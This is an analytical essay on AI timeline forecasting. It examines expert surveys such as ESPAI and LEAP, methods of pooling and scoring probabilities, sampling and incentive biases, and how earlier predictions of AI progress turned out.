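ESPAI is best known for its HLMI forecast, but estimating the chance of superintelligence requires a second forecast. The pooled forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI. Multiplying these gives about a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. The actual figure should be somewhat higher, because HLMI could arrive after 2047 and superintelligence could still follow by 2077. For the near future, the same calculation gives 10% × 10%, or about 1% by 2029.

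These figures are rough because they assume that the wait for superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, and because different people answered the two questions. The respondents also answered in 2023, before the past three years of progress. Even so, different definitions alone can't explain the gap between 1% and Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%.

Patel's interview shows why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI will rapidly improve itself. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at "maybe" 10 to 20%. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as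 AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in one that isn't would raise his estimate to 50%. Both men told Patel that they did not consider the gap very large.

Erdil is a sceptic only by comparison, since his median year for full automation is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opens with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil's expected date seems to have moved closer, though full automation and AGI may not be the same event. Other sceptics argue about mechanisms without giving a probability. In September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic, Naam (2026) disputed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that self-improvement would lead to a sudden take-off. The large majority in the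 AAAI survey doubted only that scaling would lead to AGI, which is compatible with almost any date in the table.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues tested how much wording matters by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

For every milestone, one group received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other received three time spans and supplied the probabilities. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers for HLMI before any curve-fitting.

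| Chance of HLMI within | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who supplied years | 10% | – | 50% | – | 90% |
| People who supplied probabilities | – | 10% | 30% | 50% | – |

Experts asked in one format gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked in another format gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the times to a 50% chance were 17 and 34 years, still a factor of two apart.

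The same thing happened with narrower milestones. In the group that gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that retail sales would be automated by 2043. In the group that gave years, only about 15% of people said the chance would reach 50% only after 2043.

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The gap may exist because asking when an event will be 90% likely suggests that it will happen. A respondent who thinks there is a one in five chance that HLMI will never arrive has no correct answer to that question, but can easily give the probability that it will arrive within 40 years.

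The choice between HLMI and FAOL had a still larger effect. The pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of FAOL in 2116, 69 years after it did for HLMI. In theory, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The gap between the two dates also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

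Besides the differences in instructions and the confusion with adoption, the order of the questions may have contributed. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a specific job that seems hard to automate may make the automation of all jobs feel more distant. (The most popular category for the last occupation was "Computer and Mathematical", which says something about who was answering.)

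Wording effects can be much bigger for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events.

Wording is less of a problem when surveys repeat the same questions to track change. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in 2023. Even the 2023 group whose format produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner whichever format we prefer. Their answers about what follows HLMI hardly changed, and the median chance of AI being vastly better than humans within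 two years of HLMI was 10% in all three surveys.

### Turning many answers into one

Suppose every respondent has drawn a curve showing the chance of HLMI by each year. We can combine the curves either by picking a year and combining the probabilities, or by picking a probability and combining the years.

Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. Among respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

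Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median instead, which gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the years for each probability. The two methods can differ a lot. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for HLMI by 2040. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. For 2100, the same experts give 10%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is 79% and the median is 95%. The two high answers raise the mean for 2040 and the one low answer reduces it for 2100, while the median depends only on the middle answer.

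Adamczewski found this pattern in every milestone he plotted. His other large change was to combine HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question. The table compares his result with the curves from the original method.

| Pooled curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
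| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.) The combined curve reaches a 50% chance 26 years later than the well-known HLMI result, but it reaches 80% seven years earlier.

The case for combining the two questions is that readers otherwise choose the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 later papers that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which was 69 years earlier than the FAOL date, and none gave only the FAOL date.

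The case against combining the answers is that 2073 doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked. If many of them misread FAOL as requiring adoption, that error also affects the combined estimate. The equal weights are a compromise and aren't based on evidence about which wording people understood. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the answers is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that researchers should show how much experts disagree.

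The experts' answers are very far apart. For 2048, when his pooled curve stands at 20%, the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. The respondents may not have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

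On FAOL, many experts gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, and many gave probabilities near 100%, with fewer in between. When answers are split like this, one person can change the median a lot. If 51 people say 5% and 50 people say 95%, the median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean moves by less than one point. But the mean is about 50%, which nobody gave as an answer.

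### Averaging odds

Many forecasters recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

To pool n people's estimates using the geometric mean of odds, one multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. In Adamczewski's example, one expert says 1% and another says 10%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, the square root of the product is about 0.034, and the pooled probability is 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the pooled probability falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%.

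This method gives extreme answers a lot of weight. An answer of 0.1% is ten times lower than 1%, and an expert who has good reasons for the lower figure knows something important. But people also give extreme answers because they are overconfident or haven't thought carefully, and then the method gives those answers far too much weight.

How much the choice of averaging method matters depends on the answers. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures, taken as 50% and 20%, average to 35% with the ordinary mean and 33% with the geometric mean of odds. The middle half of the answers for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%, and those two endpoints average to 31% with the ordinary mean and 11% with the geometric mean of odds.

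The geometric mean of odds also fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the pooled odds zero whatever the other answers are. One remedy is to set limits, for example by treating answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%. Adamczewski found that the result depends heavily on these limits, so the method can't supply a reliable headline figure. He did learn from it how much the ordinary mean leaves out. For HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean is roughly what the geometric mean of odds would be if all answers below 10% were treated as 10% and all answers above 90% as 90%.

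Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass exactly through all three, and the pooled forecast hardly changed, even though the gamma curves can be badly wrong for an individual. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the gamma curve gave 99.98%.

### Reading LEAP's numbers

Multiplying the two answers from LEAP's experts, as in the opening section, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median year near 2057. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 40% by 2047.

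That multiplication is only an approximation, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panel members give chances of 60%, 80% and 99% that AGI comes by 2100, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it comes by 2050 if it comes by 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the three members' own products depends on which answers belong to the same person.

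| How the answers pair up | Each person's chance of AGI by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 60% with 20%, 80% with 50%, 99% with 90% | 12%, 40%, 89% | 40% |
| 60% with 50%, 80% with 20%, 99% with 90% | 30%, 16%, 89% | 30% |
| 60% with 90%, 80% with 20%, 99% with 50% | 54%, 16%, 50% | 50% |

The right procedure is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the products. The organisers could do this with the individual responses, but readers with only the published medians can't.

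The institute's post on these results also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. In a footnote, it has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder and should come later. The detailed question matches the main text, so the footnote is probably a mistake, but a reader who relied on it would think the 2050 date applied to the harder standard.

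The institute made a more serious mistake in 2025, when it published LEAP's first results. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the panel had answered a different question. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched what had happened.

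An expected share of votes isn't a probability. One panelist might be sure that progress will be moderate but that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of a majority from zero to almost 46%.

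The three descriptions also left no option for panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario, which the post's author considered extremely aggressive. Those panelists could only predict votes for "slow", so their answers could not be distinguished from those of people who thought the description accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question from 2026 doesn't have this flaw, since it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Its answers are still forecasts of a vote, but they can be reported as probabilities.

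### Who is asked and who replies

Grace and colleagues contacted about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 survey, and 15% took part. If respondents expect AI sooner than those who didn't reply, the published dates are too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against a biased sample in ESPAI. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid participants and sent many reminders. They also compared those who replied with those who didn't. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%.

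The second difference has a small effect on the forecast dates. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If half the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier. Critics of the survey usually suspect that a correction would make it later.

Respondents' opinions are harder to check than their demographics. About one in ten had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that people who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate of extinction risk as the whole sample, so the especially interested respondents can't explain that estimate. But this check covered only risk, and people with typical views on risk could still have unusual views on when such machines will arrive.

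Publishing AI research also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts have often forecast poorly, and they treat the answers as one piece of evidence among several. LEAP tries to broaden the expertise by including economists, policy researchers and industry leaders alongside AI scientists. It also includes superforecasters, who have strong records on short-term questions. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the panel also included around 1,400 especially engaged members of the public.

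The spring 2026 wave asked when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting records rather than for work in AI, gave the earliest median answer, 2028. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which also makes it possible to distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responded. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 10 for something comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but barely changed for the public. In 2026, experts gave an average probability of 11% to level 10, which would probably require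 something like superintelligence.

### Who has a stake

Anthropic's staff benefit if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful, and people who already believe it are more likely to work there. Both could make their forecasts too optimistic. But they also see unreleased models and use AI more intensively than most people, which could make their forecasts more accurate.

Sacher and colleagues give some evidence that experience matters. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% reported that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected the same of their own jobs. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally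 strong.

The groups therefore seem to reason similarly but from different expectations about what AI will be able to do. That doesn't settle whose expectations are right. Software engineers at an AI company do the kind of work AI does best, so their experience could mislead them about other jobs even if they report it accurately.

A model can also magnify small differences in belief. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the researchers fed each participant's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The study covered 1,334 members of staff and 10,980 American adults. The median forecast for American GDP growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap.

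Individual forecasters have interests too. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, so his reputation would suffer if progress stalled. But we can't tell from these interests whether a forecast is wrong, or in which direction. Erdil, for example, works for a leading AI company but gave the lowest of the three numbers.

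### Shared evidence

Pooling works best when people make different mistakes. If everyone relies on the same misleading chart, the average will be misleading too, however many people contribute to it. Statisticians can express this as the number of fully independent people whose average would be equally reliable. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is c, that number is

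n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the ESPAI question on HLMI. If their errors were uncorrelated, they would largely cancel out. If the correlation between any two people's errors were just 0.1, the average of all the answers would be only about as accurate as the average from ten independent people, and with a correlation of 0.5, only two. Nobody can measure this correlation for a one-off event such as HLMI. The narrow confidence interval around the published curve doesn't account for it, because the interval shows only how precisely the survey measured researchers' average opinion.

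When forecasters agree, the right combined answer also depends on whether they share evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, and each then finds evidence that is six times as likely if superintelligence is coming soon as if it isn't. Each arrives at 40%. If they found the same evidence, the combined answer should still be 40%. If they found two independent pieces, the evidence together is 36 times as likely if superintelligence is coming soon, and the combined answer should be 80%. The averaging methods above would give 40% in both cases, because an average always lies between the answers that go into it.

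The forecasts of November 2026 look much more like the first case. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he moved from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He begins with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which also led the AI Futures Project to change its dates. Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, worked with him on significant parts of the essay. Patel's new forecast may well be right, but it adds much less to Kokotajlo's than a matching forecast based on other evidence would.

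## How earlier forecasts turned out

Pooling methods usually don't give more weight to forecasters with better records. If some people have predicted AI progress better than others, their estimates for superintelligence should perhaps count for more. Identifying them requires a way to score probabilities, because a 30% forecast isn't simply right or wrong when the event happens.

### Scoring a probability

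A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events she gives a 20% chance should happen. But calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

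The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For one question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Her overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help on average. A forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.25 if she says 10%.

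Good forecasters' scores differ only slightly. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives October 2025 scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5, where lower is better. A calibrated forecaster would expect to score about 0.081 by answering about 9% or 91% to every question, and about 0.101 by answering about 11% or 89%.

A single event is weak evidence about which of two forecasters is better. Suppose Ann gives an event a 5% chance, Bob gives it 30%, and it happens. Bob gets the better Brier score, 0.49 against 0.90, but Ann's forecast could still have been right, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Bob thought the event six times as likely as Ann did, so the odds that he has the better understanding should rise sixfold. If we trusted them equally before, we should now think it 86% likely that Bob understands better. If Ann's record had favoured her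 by ten to one, we should still favour her, by ten to six.

If the event hadn't happened, trust would have shifted towards Ann by a ratio of only 95 to 70, or about 1.36 to 1. It takes about six such non-events to cancel one surprise. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to dramatic change can therefore build a good record over years and lose it quickly.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the average probabilities participants gave to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks for competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

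| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Shift in trust towards the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

If these four events were independent, we would multiply the ratios, and our trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters would increase 65-fold. But language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise probably explains most of each result. If we count the four as a single event, our relative trust in the experts would increase only about two- to fourfold.

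The experts had no such advantage in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so the more optimistic group, which had been more accurate on AI, was less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

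Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but not clearly better than extending the trend.

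### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
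| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
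| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold from there in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

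The respondents also estimated the chance that AI models would reach higher risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework during 2025. Their medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological or similar weapons. Models reached higher levels in all three areas that year. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to show that the group forecasts risks badly.

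Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July. On the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026.

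Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read benchmark scores too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

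Underestimates were easier to find than overestimates because Todd reviewed the forecasts in October, when AI could already have beaten a year-end forecast but it was too early to say that it had fallen short of one. For example, Todd predicted that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and thinks this may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so the underestimates concern AI's capabilities and sales more than its effect on the economy.

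### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* mostly erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They revised this to about 75% using data up to July. At 65%, something the scenario placed a year after its publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

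The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction at the end of 2025. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had predicted for the largest AI company.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them into categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave 58 to 66% in February. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had reasons to prefer the grouped figure, but switching to equal weighting would have raised it as much as the next five months of data did.

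In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between roughly August 2027 and December 2028. But the graded predictions cover the period before AI was supposed to transform AI research. We can't tell from them whether AI will later speed up that research as much as the scenario assumes, so dates based on a single pace could be much too early or much too late.

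Being somewhat late is also less of a failure than it may seem, because the writers' own median dates were later than the scenario's.

### A major mathematics problem

The largest recent surprise came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one before AI's recent advances. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but Fortune (2026) reports that he and his collaborator also used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI in their work on the problem. The dispute therefore makes little difference to forecasts of whether AI could contribute this much to a solution.

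| Forecast made | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median year about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 |
| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI superforecasters | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 | 5% |

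The first row comes from Todd, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey behind it. LEAP (2025) gives the wording for the second row, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* gives its probability. The third row comes from Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

A median year of 2054 and a 5% chance may reflect similar beliefs, even though the median sounds far more mistaken. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, and the LEAP forecast would imply about 6%. The real figures were probably lower, since most people expected AI to improve over time and would have put more probability in later years.

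Few people predicted this. Todd had given a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because of doubts that success on problems with known answers would lead so soon to original ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt's correct forecast counts in his favour, but so many people make bold public predictions about AI that some were bound to come true.

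### Predictions that came too early

Older forecasts often expected progress too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years later. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. After 61 years, they still can't.

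In a 2012 analysis, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third said it would arrive roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and both resembled predictions that had already failed. According to BreezyScroll, the philosopher Émile Torres used research from 2012 to argue that surveys of AI experts have a poor record and are no reason to panic.

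This record is biased because, until human-level AI exists, a prediction of its arrival date can be proven wrong only by being too early. Nobody could yet say that a 1965 prediction of the year 2200 was too late, for example. The failed predictions show that confident people were often wrong, but they can't show that forecasters as a whole expected AI too soon.

### Whether to correct today's forecasts

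One could try to correct a new forecast using the size of past errors. Suppose a forecaster expects superintelligence in three years. The table shows how long the wait would be if her error were similar to each of three earlier ones.

| Earlier forecast | Actual pace, compared with the forecast | Three years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion, 1958 | A quarter | 12 years |
| *AI 2027*, as graded in July 2026 | Three quarters | 4 years |
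| Todd's FrontierMath score for 2030 | About five times | 7 months |

Earlier forecasts can therefore be used to support almost any correction to current ones, depending on which case seems most similar. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Without more resolved forecasts, it is hard to tell which of these errors is typical.

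The recent underestimates deserve more weight for questions about benchmarks and revenue, because they concern today's methods and several groups made the same mistake. Anyone who still expects progress to return to its pre-2024 pace should probably raise their estimates. But many forecasters have already done this, and correcting their new forecasts for their old errors would count the same evidence twice. Their adjustments may still be too small, as Cotra's was for time horizons in January 2026.

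The same correction is harder to justify for superintelligence. People mostly underestimated AI's progress on work with checkable answers, and superintelligence also requires the abilities at which AI is weakest. Simon made the mistake of generalizing from one kind of work to the rest. He had helped to build a program that proved theorems in logic, and he expected machines to master all other work within decades. Current AI is far more general than that program, so neither his mistake nor accurate forecasts of mathematics scores can establish whether today's forecasters are right about superintelligence.

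### From short questions to superintelligence

Forecasters' short-term accuracy has so far given us little basis for choosing between their long-term forecasts. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later.

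People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil had argued that human-level AI was decades away, largely because he trusted benchmarks less than Lifland did as a guide to it, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

One unresolved tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, trust in the experts relative to the superforecasters should increase by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it should decrease by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09.

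*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, looked for early evidence that would bring opposing sides together. In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median forecast moved from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

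The participants proposed questions, most of which would be answered by 2030, and estimated how much each possible answer would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

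An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps to explain why even a good indicator does so little. A sceptic starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. Her average expected estimate is

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 1%

The average of her possible later estimates has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected to become more worried on average, she should be more worried already. Even if the warning sign appears, her estimate remains far below her opponents' 20%.

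The 5% figure is for catastrophe and doesn't directly apply to superintelligence. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

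The disagreement partly reflected broader views of the world. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments, while the worried group gave those arguments more weight. One indicator could not test such general assumptions. But in 2023 the participants could only guess how they would react to future evidence. METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts at once this November, so people may sometimes change their views more than they expect.

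### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now also ask AI for a probability. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about events and data series. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The organisers caution that the comparison becomes less reliable with time because the human forecasts date from 2024.

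*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their answers. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had seen. A system can match good forecasters by copying market prices, but it can't do this on questions that no market covers.

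The forecasting website Metaculus ran a more direct comparison in spring 2026. On 99 questions, a team of AI systems finished only slightly behind ten professional forecasters, and the difference could have been due to chance. The professionals had won clearly in the previous comparison, in 2025. In 2026, nine of the ten still beat every individual AI system. By November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters matched or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

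AI forecasters have been less successful at predicting progress in AI itself. Both AI and human forecasters gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026, and Alexander writes that both have underestimated AI progress every year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that experts on AI have predicted its progress better than superforecasters have.

One possible cause is forecasters' habit of favouring the status quo. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters, in their instructions, that good forecasters do this because the world usually changes slowly. Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration made a similar assumption. The habit is sound for most elections and wars, but for a fast-moving technology it will often produce forecasts that are too low. If human and AI forecasters share it, their agreement on 5% added little evidence for that figure.

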